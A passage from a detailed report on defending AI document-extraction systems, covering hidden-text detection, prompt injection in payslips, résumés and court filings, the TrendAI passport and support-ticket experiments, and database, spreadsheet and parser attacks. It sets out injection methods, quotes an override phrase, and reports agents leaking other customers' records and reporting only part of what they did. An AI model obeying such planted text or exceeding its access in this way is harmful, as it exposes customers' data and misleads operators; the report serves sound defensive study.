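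Cost may explain why systems extract a document's text instead of reading the page as people see it. Li estimates that rendering a document and having a model read the images costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text. Reading images also brings back the risk of misreading a digit.

### Comparing the text with the page

Another approach keeps the parser but checks its text against the rendered page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a detector that gives a model both versions of a résumé and asks it what appears only in the parsed text. They estimate that 92.7% of the detector's flags were correct. It took 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents per résumé. It sometimes reported visible text as hidden, and it timed out on some very long résumés.

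The cheaper detector, used for the main count, took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent. It first looks for text that is tiny, pale or otherwise barely visible, then asks a model whether each suspicious passage is an attempt at manipulation. It would probably miss an altered font, because it would not flag a digit in ordinary black type.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) renders the part of the page where a passage should appear, runs OCR on the image, and looks for words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. This works however the words were hidden. PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, a rate of about 0.09%. It took an average of 68 seconds per paper.

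PhantomLint keeps its false alarm rate low by running OCR only on passages that resemble a list of suspicious phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A hidden field value such as "monthly income 4,300" resembles none of them, so the tool would never compare it with the page. Murray also found most of the test documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the list, which made the documents easier to detect.

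A lender could apply the same comparison to every extracted value and skip the list of phrases. If the parser returned an income of 4,300 and OCR of the same spot showed 3,400, the system could send the case to a person. This would catch hidden facts as well as instructions, but OCR mistakes could cause false alarms.

### Rebuilding the visible view

Li proposes Prism, a faster defence for Office files. It uses the format's published rules to work out what a person would see. It removes hidden text, includes footers that belong to the page and applies number formats, so for the budget it gives the model the displayed 1,000 instead of the stored 1,000,000. This takes about half a millisecond per document.

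The rules do not settle every case. In Li's example, a Word document reads "the contract is valid", with "not" in a floating text box. Whether a reader sees "the contract is not valid" depends on where the viewing software places the box. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, has a vision model read both images and reports any disagreement. This takes about 12 seconds, and nearly all presentations need it.

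Prism removed the false reading in all five attacks and in 28 other files that Li made to test it. Those 28 files were variations on four of the attacks, leaving out the one on text order, so they provide little evidence of how Prism would handle new methods. Li also ran Prism as a checker beside another parser, where it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. Several of those five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. To avoid false alarms on ordinary slides, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss some attacks on reading order.

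### Searching for signs of hidden text

A detector can also examine a PDF's internal structure before anything extracts its text. To test this, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) created *CrackedPDFs*, a set of 29,322 PDFs, about a third of which contain hidden instructions. Their best detector combined features of the file's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 files not used in training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 out of 1. It missed 2 of 973 manipulated files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

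The paper does not claim that the detector would do as well on real PDFs. The files were one-page documents from a known generator, and the tests did not include scans, unfamiliar hiding methods or attackers who adapt to the detector. Results varied when one type of attack was left out of the training data. With messages spelled out by the first letters of words or lines, the detector ranked the manipulated file above its harmless counterpart only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

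The share of manipulated files also affects how many alarms are false. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 files, 1% of them manipulated, and the detector performs as it did in the test. It would find almost all of the 100 manipulated files but also flag about 400 honest ones, so about four out of five alarms would be false. The benchmark also covers only hidden instructions, so it doesn't measure how well the detector would find a hidden income figure.

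Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for structural signs of all 25 of their methods, including those that need no hidden text. It took less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. But it reported font problems in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers, and all 30 of the reports they checked by hand were harmless. They recommend using it to choose which files to compare with the rendered page, not to reject files outright.

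### What a page image leaves open

A page image shows what a program drew, which may include things a person doesn't notice, such as very small text. In Li's tests, text half a point high got past Prism's rules and a check that read the text layer of the rendered PDF. Li had not yet tested whether reading the image would solve the problem. That may depend on resolution, since a high resolution can preserve tiny text for the model, but lowering it can lose genuine small print.

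Faint text causes a similar problem. Murray found that OCR could read nearly white letters that people cannot see on a white page. If OCR reads the hidden words, they match the parser's text and the comparison does not detect them. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

One of the two rendering programs in Prism misreads the number format in the budget example. A lender that renders spreadsheets with one program while its staff open them in another may therefore still give its model different figures from the ones its staff see.

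An applicant can also avoid all these checks by putting the false figure in plain view. If a forged payslip shows an income of 4,300 in ordinary black type, the parser, the OCR software and the loan officer all read the same number, so comparing their readings shows no difference.

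## Text in a document that the model obeys as an instruction

In a prompt injection, the model obeys text in the document as an instruction, such as to report a particular income or leave out a warning. This differs from a forged payslip, which gives the software a false fact.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

A language model receives the lender's instructions, the schema and the payslip as one sequence of text. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues explain in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) that the model must use meaning and context to tell instructions from data.

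Ordinary database software can avoid this problem because a programmer can send it a command and a value separately, and it will store the value as plain text even if the value looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can label parts of the model's input as instructions or as documents, and providers train their models to take account of the labels, but a model may still follow an instruction that appears in text labeled as a document.

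The model can obey text that isn't hidden, since hiding it only keeps people from noticing. A technical note from TRT-7, a regional labour court in Brazil, lists the ordinary body of a petition among the places where someone can put an instruction. Giving the model an image of each page keeps out most invisible text, but it doesn't keep out instructions printed in plain view. If a lender uses straight-through processing, nobody opens the file, so the applicant has little reason to hide anything.

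### Three hard cases

Prompt injection depends on what the model does with the text, so the wording alone doesn't always settle whether a document contains one.

Suppose a payslip carries a visible note, "treat as verified", which a payroll clerk may have written for a colleague. If the software copies the note into a comments field, nothing has gone wrong. If the model follows the note as an instruction and sets an "income verified" field to "yes", that is prompt injection, even though the clerk meant no harm. The model might instead take the note as evidence that somebody had checked the income. In that case it would be accepting an unsupported claim rather than obeying an instruction, but the lender would see the same "yes" in the database. The lender can avoid both problems by removing the "income verified" field from the extraction schema and letting only its own verification program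 fill it in.

Some forms contain instructions that the model needs to follow. An income form might include an instruction to calculate monthly income by multiplying weekly pay by 52 and dividing by 12. An applicant who earns 800 a week then has a monthly income of 3,467. If the applicant also has monthly debt payments of 1,500, the debt-to-income ratio is 43.3%, above the lender's limit of 40%. The lender wants the model to apply this rule, so following it is not prompt injection.

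The applicant supplies the file and could change the rule to "multiply by five". The monthly income would then be 4,000 and the ratio 37.5%, although the weekly pay on the page would still be true. The page doesn't show the model who wrote the rule. A safer design would extract the weekly pay and leave the arithmetic to the lender's own code.

A CV that falsely describes a payroll clerk as a finance director is data injection, because it contains no instruction and a model that copies the title has done its job correctly. This affects which defence will work, because software that removes instructions from documents would leave the false title in place, while a call to the former employer would expose it.

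### What an instruction can change

The table gives invented examples of five effects on extraction.

| Effect | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one field | The model returns an income of 4,300 when the payslip shows 3,400 | A plausible number |
| Suppressing a warning | The model answers "no" in a field for signs of alteration | The same answer as for an honest file |
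| Omitting a clause | The model leaves out a contract's early termination fee | An empty field, or nothing if the schema has no field for the fee |
| Changing a classification | The model records a high-risk applicant as low-risk | A permitted category |
| Stopping the task | The model returns an error message and no values | A failed case |

Structured output limits some of these effects. A field that accepts only numbers cannot hold an error message, for example, but it can still hold the 4,300 that the loan applicant wants the model to enter.

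If the lender uses the same model to extract values and to report suspicious text, a planted instruction can easily suppress the warning because it can influence both answers. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong value because the reviewer has no value to question. The intelligence centre of the state courts in Minas Gerais, Brazil (CIJMG), gives a hypothetical example in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). A hidden instruction makes a model leave the other side's arguments out of a case summary and classify the case as extremely urgent.

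The harm from stopping the task depends on what the operator does with failed cases. If a clerk reviews them, the harm is mostly the clerk's lost time. If the software carries on whenever a check returns no result, an applicant could skip the check by causing an error.

### Instructions in uploaded documents

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025), Lian, Wang and colleagues tested seven chat services through their ordinary websites. They placed one instruction in the middle of a harmless Word document, without hiding or disguising it, and made a general request of each service, such as asking for a summary. Four versions of the instruction told the model to return a false error message, replace the summary with an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website, or describe the document as worthless.

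Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent users to the website and gave the negative description, while Perplexity gave only the negative description. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. The attacks succeeded in 15 of the 28 combinations of service and instruction.

The negative description worked on five services, compared with three for the false error message. A biased judgement may be harder to block than a complete change of task, because the model still appears to be doing what the user asked. In an extraction system, the closest equivalent to a biased judgement is a wrong classification.

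Lian and colleagues recorded each result only as a success or a failure, so their results do not give a success rate. Kimi sometimes gave different answers to identical tests, so a service that passed might fail on another attempt. The tests also involved summaries, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Planted text in résumés

Akdemir and Levy, two employees of the job site Indeed, studied a task closer to field extraction in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, presented at a 2025 workshop. They tested software that compares a résumé with an employer's criteria. For each criterion, the model returns a label from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence that the applicant meets it.

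Akdemir and Levy used an AI model and examples from real résumés to help write ten texts designed to raise the labels. They inserted three copies of one text at a time between the work experience and education sections in a résumé. They tried the ten texts on five OpenAI models in 24 set-ups, for a total of 1,200 experiments. The set-ups differed in where the résumé appeared in the model's input, how it was marked, what warnings the model received, and whether the schema had a field for reporting manipulation.

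Each experiment used the same 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria in total. An attack counted as a success if it reduced the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Average of all set-ups | Weakest set-up | Strongest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
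| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The averages combine set-ups that had defences with others that had none, so they do not describe a system that anyone would run. The range for GPT-4.1 mini is more informative because it shows how much the set-up mattered. With the same ten texts, results ranged from every attack succeeding to no detected successes.

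Every set-up used structured output, so the model always had to return a permitted label, but many attacks still succeeded. Changing which message contained the résumé also made little difference. Without warnings, tags or the extra reporting field, the attacks succeeded 50% of the time when the résumé was in the developer's message, 52% in the user's message and 54% in a message reserved for material fetched by a tool.

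The strongest defence put the résumé in the user's message, inside tags marking it as untrusted, and warned the model immediately before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 4%. Honest candidates' résumés carried the same warning, and Akdemir and Levy left the effect on the overall quality of the extracted data for later work, so an employer would need to check whether the warning lowers those candidates' labels.

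Some labels may also have changed even when the success rate was 0%. If about a third of the 485 labels were 0 at the start and the statistical correction covered all 1,200 experiments, an attack had to remove roughly 55 zeros to count as a success. A smaller change could still help an individual applicant.

The most successful text, which worked in 46.7% of experiments, claimed that the company's chief executive had already approved the candidate. An appeal about the candidate's charity work succeeded in only 8.3%. Both combined a false or unproven claim with a request for high ratings, so real attempts may mix prompt injection with data injection.

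### Court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

A labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on a worker's petition on 12 May 2026 and fined two lawyers for white text in it. The text was an instruction for any AI reading the petition to contest it superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the job of the defendant's lawyer, so the instruction may have been better suited to the employer's software than to the court's.

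The employer never filed a defence, so the instruction did not affect one. According to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the judge decided that the lawyers committed the offence when they filed the document, whether or not an AI followed the instruction. The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (US$16,000), which is half the legal maximum. The court also reported the lawyers to the bar.

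Accounts of how the court found the text differ slightly. Brazil's labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu. The court that developed it says Galileu identified the attempt and alerted the judge, in a notice copied in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, adds that Galileu stopped the passage before its model could process it. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar in the state of Mato Grosso, says the judge found the text while examining the file, and doubts that court systems in general have automatic filters.

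Both accounts could be true if Galileu raised the alert and the judge then changed the text's colour to read it. The case is good evidence that screening can catch plain white text, but we can't tell from one success how many other instructions Galileu misses.

Other Brazilian cases followed. In Bahia, a labour court fined a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden instruction, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). In Rondônia, the bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation over hidden commands in a petition, Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reported.

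In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion in which he had hidden an instruction, in white text, for any AI reviewing the motion to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed the text on a printout and ordered him to explain it. The man then hid messages in more filings, including one on the morning of the hearing.

The man said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Spader did not find this credible. The court does not use AI to review filings, so there was no system for the instruction to influence, but Spader sanctioned him anyway, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The man must now file on paper instead of electronically, but he can continue his case.

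Spader also pointed out a gap in Connecticut's new court rule on AI. The rule requires people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it, but it does not cover someone who manipulates the material that another person's tool will read.

Neither the Parauapebas case nor the Connecticut case involved a model that followed the instruction. Courts can punish only attempts that somebody notices, so a search of court decisions will tend to miss the ones that worked.

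### A reported bypass of a product check

*How a 30-Word PDF Approved Unsafe Products for Shipment* (Mound, 2026) reports a successful attack by the security firm Shinobi Security, which was testing an unnamed retailer's system for checking laboratory reports. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the result. Suppliers upload a report, and a language model extracts details such as the order number and whether the product passed its test. Other software uses these details to decide whether the product can ship.

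Shinobi uploaded a PDF with no laboratory results. It had 30 words of ordinary visible text stating that a safety test had been passed and that the order and product numbers were valid. The model returned those answers, although it marked the laboratory as invalid.

The text consisted of false statements and contained no explicit order, so by the definitions used here the case is closer to data injection, although Mound calls it prompt injection. Some of the statements used the names of the software's own output fields, so the model may have treated them as answers to copy, or it may just as well have accepted them as facts about the product. A filter that looked for commands might have found nothing to remove.

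Mound's evidence does not fully support the title of his article. He discusses what would have happened if the flaw had reached production, which suggests that no unsafe product shipped. In his published example, the order and product numbers in the PDF match those in the upload request, so the software may have been right to accept them. The clearest failure is the passed test, because the file contained no results to support it. Mound recommends having the model extract the measurements and ordinary code decide whether they pass.

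The attack also took several tries. Some of Shinobi's earlier PDFs had no effect, and others changed only one or two fields. Shinobi used the model's response to each PDF to improve the next one.

### Filters, detectors and trained models

An operator can try to remove instructions from a document before the main model reads it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to do this. The filter receives the operator's task and the document, and writes a copy without the planted instructions. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples, both unchanged and with simulated attacks inserted at different positions.

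The filter needs to know the task because some instructions belong in the document, such as a to-do list in an email. Wang and colleagues report that DataFilter lowered the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% across three benchmarks, while reducing performance on ordinary tasks by about 1%.

Those benchmarks tested general tasks and agents that use tools. Contracts would be a harder test, since many clauses require someone to act, such as by giving 30 days' notice. If the filter deleted such a clause, it would cause an omission. The filter also writes a new copy of the document, so it could introduce errors. Early versions sometimes invented text after removing an attack, and the researchers changed the training to prevent this. An operator who uses such a filter should keep the original file and check extracted values against it.

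A detector leaves the document unchanged and reports whether it appears to contain an attack. The operator can then reject the file or send it to a person. Wang and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with GPT-4o as the main model. The table shows how often the two strongest types of attack succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Success rates of the two attacks |
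|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.2% and 42.5% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks | 25.9% and 35.7% |
| DataSentinel | Detects attacks | 36.7% and 36.6% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the operator's task after the document | 21.8% and 18.9% |
| PromptArmor | Asks another model to find the planted text, then removes it | 2.5% and 0.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites the document without the planted text | 0.2% and 0.0% |

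PromptArmor did far better on AgentDojo than in the hireEZ résumé test, probably because every AgentDojo attack contains an instruction to the model, while most of the hidden résumé text did not.

Developers can also train the main model to keep instructions and data separate. They insert simulated instructions into the material for ordinary tasks and train the model to complete only the original task. Some add a special marker between the task and the material. Wang and colleagues consider this training effective when done well, but it requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A lender that pays to use a commercial model has to rely on the provider to do the training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that no major provider offered a model that was secure in this way, despite repeated attempts.

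The easiest option is to add a warning to the operator's instructions. The note from the Minas Gerais courts suggests wording that tells a model to ignore any instructions from the parties, report them to the judge, and draft a section imposing the maximum fine on the party responsible. A false alarm would produce a draft penalty against an innocent party, though the note requires court staff to review everything the model writes.

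Smith (2026) reports in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that the providers he and his colleagues spoke to treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can certify a document as free of prompt injection.

### Attackers who adapt and retry

A defence can work well against known attacks but fail against one designed to evade it. DataSentinel gives a second model the document along with a simple task whose answer is known, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't return that answer. Researchers had reported near-perfect results for detectors of this kind. When Choudhary and colleagues adapted their attack to the method, the detection rate fell to as low as 1.5%, and the main model followed the planted instruction in up to 88% of cases.

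The researchers also warn that models trained to ignore instructions in documents often remain vulnerable to attacks unlike those in their training. Wang and colleagues did not test DataFilter against attacks optimised by a computer program, and they accept that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence.

A low average success rate can give a false sense of security, because an applicant can resubmit a document, just as they could after a poor scan. Even if the attacker never adapts the attack, 20 independent attempts with a 2% chance of success each give a 33% chance of at least one success.

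Attempts may not be independent, though. An average success rate of 2% could also mean that two out of 100 planted texts work every time and the other 98 never work. In that case, resubmitting a failed text won't help, but an applicant who finds one that works can use it on every application and share it with others.

The résumé study has a similar pattern. Under its strongest defence, the average success rate was 4%, and all the successes came from two of the ten texts on one model, GPT-4.1 nano. Those two texts succeeded whether or not the schema included the field for reporting manipulation. An employer using that model would be wrong to treat 4% as the risk from each applicant, because the risk depends on whether the applicant has found a text that works.

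Limits on repeated uploads offer less protection if the lender uses a model that anyone can rent, because an applicant can test many versions of a document on the same model and send the lender only the one that works.

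## How a malicious document reaches the database

An instruction planted in a payslip to raise the extracted income affects one loan application. It can do much more damage if the model reading the payslip can also search and change the lender's records. An applicant who has no access to those records can then reach them by uploading a document that steers the model.

### The passport experiment

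The security company TrendAI demonstrated this with passports, which banks collect to verify new customers' identities in know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a test system that TrendAI researchers built to imitate such a check.

A customer uploaded a passport image through a website, and OCR software converted it into text. Claude Code, acting as the extraction agent, received only the text, not the image. It picked out fields such as the surname, document number and issuing authority and wrote them to a database. The website then showed the fields to the customer for confirmation.

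The customer could only upload a passport and view their own record, while the agent could read and change every customer's record. Nothing checked the agent's values before they reached the database.

The researchers made a passport image with extra text that resembled an internal note about an incomplete record. The agent followed the note, looked up other customers' recent passports, and copied details such as names, birth dates and document numbers into the "authority" field of the attacker's own record. The confirmation page then displayed them to the attacker. The planted text didn't name any database tools, so the agent chose which ones to use.

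The agent had technical permission for every step, so a log of permitted operations would show nothing unusual, but the bank had never authorised it to copy one customer's data into another's record.

### How much the experiment proves

TrendAI used AI agents to generate 200 planted texts and tried them on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. It plotted which runs leaked all or part of the data but gave no success rates in its write-up. It says that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one text, so a single partial leak was enough to count a vendor. Each text ran only once on each model, so the results don't show how reliably a successful text would work again.

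Some of TrendAI's other accounts of the attack make stronger claims than its main report. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* says the attack was "reproduced across 13 frontier models". A summary of a conference talk by TrendAI (2026) refers to a "real-world stack", meaning a combination of real software products, but the main report calls the system a proof of concept. TrendAI has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their existing defences are inadequate.

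The experiment is good evidence that a system with this design can leak records, but it doesn't show how many banks use one. TrendAI accepts that the risk to a real system depends on its permissions and checks. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes an industrial KYC system in which staff review every extracted field before a decision, and treats this review as a regulatory requirement. Even so, the review would come too late to prevent a leak if the customer saw the confirmation page first.

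Bulatov, in *KYC in the age of LLMs*, says the agent sent all the stored personal data to an external address. In TrendAI's own report of the attack, the data instead went into the attacker's record and appeared on the bank's website. Blocking outgoing connections would stop the attack Bulatov describes but not the one TrendAI reported.

Bulatov, the chief technology officer of the OCR company OCR Studio, recommends OCR as a safer way to extract data. OCR software can't obey an instruction, but the OCR in TrendAI's system still passed the planted text to the agent.

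### Extracted text in a database command

An attacker doesn't always need an agent. Extracted text can also cause harm when an ordinary program treats it as code.

Most business databases accept commands in a language called SQL, in which an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text. Suppose a lender's program builds each command by joining fixed words to the extracted surname. The surname O'Brien would break the command, because the database would treat the apostrophe as the end of the name. An attacker could exploit the same mistake to add their own commands, which is known as SQL injection.

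The standard protection is a parameterised query, which is a command with placeholders for values. The program sends the values separately, so the database stores "O'Brien" as plain text.

This works only if the programmer writes the command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, discuss chatbots in which a model writes the whole command from a request in ordinary language. An attacker can then ask for the contents of a table without knowing any SQL. They conclude that the model usually doesn't create the weakness but gives the attacker a new way to reach it.

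TrendAI found an example in a connector that was supposed to give AI agents read-only access to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The connector started a read-only session, then passed on whatever the agent wrote. The database accepted several commands at once, and one of them could end the read-only session.

In TrendAI's test, a planted support ticket made an agent using a faulty database connector post secret login tokens in a comment that the attacker could read. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times before Docker, which hosted it, removed it in 2026. A database account without write permission would have blocked the comment despite the fault.

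### Formulas and scripts

Extracted text that is harmless in the database may run as code when someone opens it in another program. For example, if a lender exports loan applications to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program may treat an employer's name that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The formula could change what the loan officer sees or, in some programs, send data from other cells to an outside address.

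The export program can prevent this by marking the cell as text, but CSV, a plain-text table format, has no cell types. Programmers often add a character in front of a suspicious value instead, which changes the data for any other program that reads the file. Rejecting every value that begins with a symbol would also reject negative amounts.

A script hidden in the employer's name may also run in a reviewer's browser if the lender's review page inserts the name into its HTML without escaping it. The script would run under the reviewer's login, with the reviewer's permissions instead of an agent's, so it might be able to approve the loan.

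The control is output encoding, which replaces characters with a special meaning so that the browser displays them as text. The program should encode a value each time it displays it, because spreadsheets and web pages need different encodings.

Searching the uploaded document for scripts is less reliable because a script can be encoded. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on the chat website of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the model decoded a script and the website ran it. The script could then read the user's login token. A filter looking for ordinary script in the original message could have missed the encoded version.

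### Stored text that another model reads later

An extraction model can store a planted instruction without following it. Suppose the notes on a payslip contain an instruction addressed to an AI system, and the model correctly copies it into a comments field. Months later, another model reads the comments to summarise the customer's file and follows the instruction. This is called stored injection. Deleting the payslip wouldn't prevent it, because the database has its own copy of the text.

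TrendAI tested a severe form of the attack on an agent that read support tickets on a schedule and gave each one a priority. A planted ticket made the agent encrypt every customer's email address with a password the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported only that it had done so. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket's text to make the attack reliable. It worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all six.

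A model that later reads the database can cause harm even if it cannot change anything. In an example from Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, an attacker adds a record to a jobs database, and a chatbot that reads the record tells other users there are no vacancies.

An operator can reduce the risk by not storing free text that nobody needs. It can also label the remaining text as coming from an outside document and keep that label when another program copies the text. Ordinary code can then withhold the labeled text from any model that has powerful tools, though the label doesn't stop a model that reads the text from obeying it.

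### Files that attack the parser

A malicious file can also exploit a bug in the parser. The attack happens before any model reads the document, so the model's resistance to planted instructions does not prevent it.

Apache Tika, the only parser that returned the displayed amount in Li's budget test, had a flaw of this kind. Allison (2025) warned in *CVE-2025-66516* that an attacker could exploit it with a PDF containing a crafted XFA form. XFA is a fillable-form format based on XML, a language for structured data. An XML file can refer to an external entity, content stored elsewhere. A parser that follows such a reference without restrictions may read private files on the lender's server or contact systems that outsiders can't reach.

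SecurityWeek lists leaks, service failures and attackers running their own code as typical consequences of this class of flaw, but they may not all be possible in Tika. Neither Allison's advisory nor NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, mentions an actual attack.

The flaw has a critical severity score, which SecurityWeek gives as 10 out of 10 and OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives as 9.8.

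The warning, published on 4 December 2025, expanded one from August. The August warning had identified Tika's PDF module, where the malicious file enters, but the flaw was in the core module. Operators who had updated only the PDF module remained vulnerable until they updated the core to version 3.2.2 or later. An operator therefore has to know which components its parser uses as well as the parser's own version.

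Updates can't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported yet. An operator can limit the damage by running the parser in isolation, with access to the uploaded file but not to the network, other customers' files or the database password. The operator can also limit the parser's memory and running time, and start a fresh copy for each document.

Isolation wouldn't have prevented the passport leak, because the OCR software worked correctly and the harm came from what the agent did with the text. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* similarly argues that an agent locked in a container with its database can still misuse the tools inside it.

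### Permission to use one record

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs for its task. Ordinary database roles often apply to whole tables, so an agent with permission to read the passport table can read every passport in it.

For the passport system, TrendAI recommends row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that controls which rows an account can use. If the bank ties the agent's access to the current customer, a search for recent passports returns only that customer's passports. The bank's code must set the customer's identity, because if the agent could change it, planted text could make the agent switch to another customer.

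SQLite, the database in the experiment, has no row-level security, so a bank using it would need another program to limit which rows the agent could access. The task TrendAI describes seems to require only adding a new record, although TrendAI says the agent had to read the passport table to do its job. An account that could add records but not read them would also have prevented the leak.

TrendAI also recommends putting a program between the agent and the database that allows only listed operations on listed tables and columns. This program could block the command the support agent used to install encryption functions. It might not stop the passport leak by itself, since the leak used a table the agent had permission to read and write.

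A staging table holds new values separately from the main records until they pass the lender's checks, so a bad extraction can't immediately overwrite a good record. It wouldn't prevent a leak, though, if the agent could still read other customers' data and the website displayed the staged values.

The table matches each route to its main control and gives a case that the control doesn't cover.

| Route | Main control | Remaining problem |
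|---|---|---|
| An agent misuses its database access | Permission to use one record | The applicant may still alter their own record |
| Extracted text becomes part of a database command | Parameterised queries | A model may write the whole command |
| A value runs as a formula or script | Text cells and output encoding | One export or web page may lack the protection |
| Another model obeys stored text | Labels on outside text and limits on the model's tools | The model may still write a misleading summary |
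| A file exploits a parser flaw | An isolated, updated parser | The parser's output may still contain planted text |

### A safer way to store an income

A lender can close most of these routes by separating extraction from writing to the database. The model that reads the payslip has no tools, and ordinary code stores the results. For the fictional loan applicant, the process could work as follows.

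1. The website links the upload to the applicant's case number, which it takes from the login session.
2. An isolated parser turns the payslip into text.
3. The model receives the text and a schema. It returns an employer's name of up to 100 characters, a pay date, and a monthly income between 0 and 50,000.
4. Ordinary code rejects any output with extra fields, the wrong types or values outside those limits.
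5. The code performs one fixed write, `INSERT INTO staged_income (case_id, employer, pay_date, income) VALUES (?, ?, ?, ?)`. The question marks are the gaps for the values.
6. A separate program runs further checks before it moves the income into the main record and applies the lending rule.

The database account used in step 5 can only add rows to the staging table. The model never receives the account's password and never sets the case number. Each document gets a new model session, so text in one applicant's payslip can't affect the next applicant's result.

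The next table compares this process with an agent that can read and change the whole database.

| What the planted text requests | Agent with full access | Model with no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' data | The agent can look it up | The model can't reach it |
| A change to another applicant's income | The agent can make it | The code uses only the current case number |
| A status of "approved" | The agent can set it | The schema has no status field |
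| An income of 4,300 instead of 3,400 | The agent can store it | The model can return it and the code will store it |

The last request still works because 4,300 is a valid number within the permitted range and is high enough to get the loan approved. Lowering the maximum income wouldn't help, since many honest applicants earn 4,300.

A forged payslip showing 4,300 would have the same effect. Either way, the code writes to the correct field of the correct case and has permission to do so.

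The employer's name is another weak point because the field accepts free text. Even a 100-character limit leaves room for a short instruction or script, so the lender still needs to encode the name on output and be careful with any model that later reads it. The lender could instead match the name to a company register and store the company's number, but new or foreign employers might be missing from the register.

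### Published designs and what they cost

The loan process always follows the same steps, so ordinary code can control it. Researchers have proposed similar separations for agents that must choose their own steps.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted documents. Those go to a quarantined model that has no tools. Its answers are stored in named containers, and ordinary software moves the contents without showing them to the privileged model. Planted text can still change an answer, such as the wording of an email that the software later sends.

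This separation also makes some tasks impossible, because the privileged model can't base a decision on an answer it can't read. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction written by an attacker.

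The table compares three agents with and without this protection. It shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it, and how many attacks succeeded.

| Task | Completed, unprotected | Completed, protected | Attacks succeeded, unprotected | Attacks succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
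| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Protection reduced performance only slightly in the first two tasks, but the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer fixes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful detail from the written bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable schema for that agent, and running two models costs more than running one.

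The 0% figures cover planted instructions. Jacob and colleagues say that an attacker could still mislead the protected agent with false information. Their shopping agent has some protection because it uses the median score from all of a product's reviews, so one dishonest review may have little effect. A lender with a single payslip lacks this protection because it has no other payslips to offset a false one.

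An income fits one of the types permitted in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), but a person's name does not. The paper allows free text if the user approves each answer after seeing the question, the source and the proposed text. This is practical for an occasional name, but almost every loan application contains names and addresses, so a lender that followed the same rule would have to give up straight-through processing.

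*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code checks each extracted value against the rules for its type. For some values, the system also asks a model that has seen the task but not the page for the expected answer. This can work for the web address of a well-known software project, but not for an applicant's income, which a model can't know without reading the payslip or another record.

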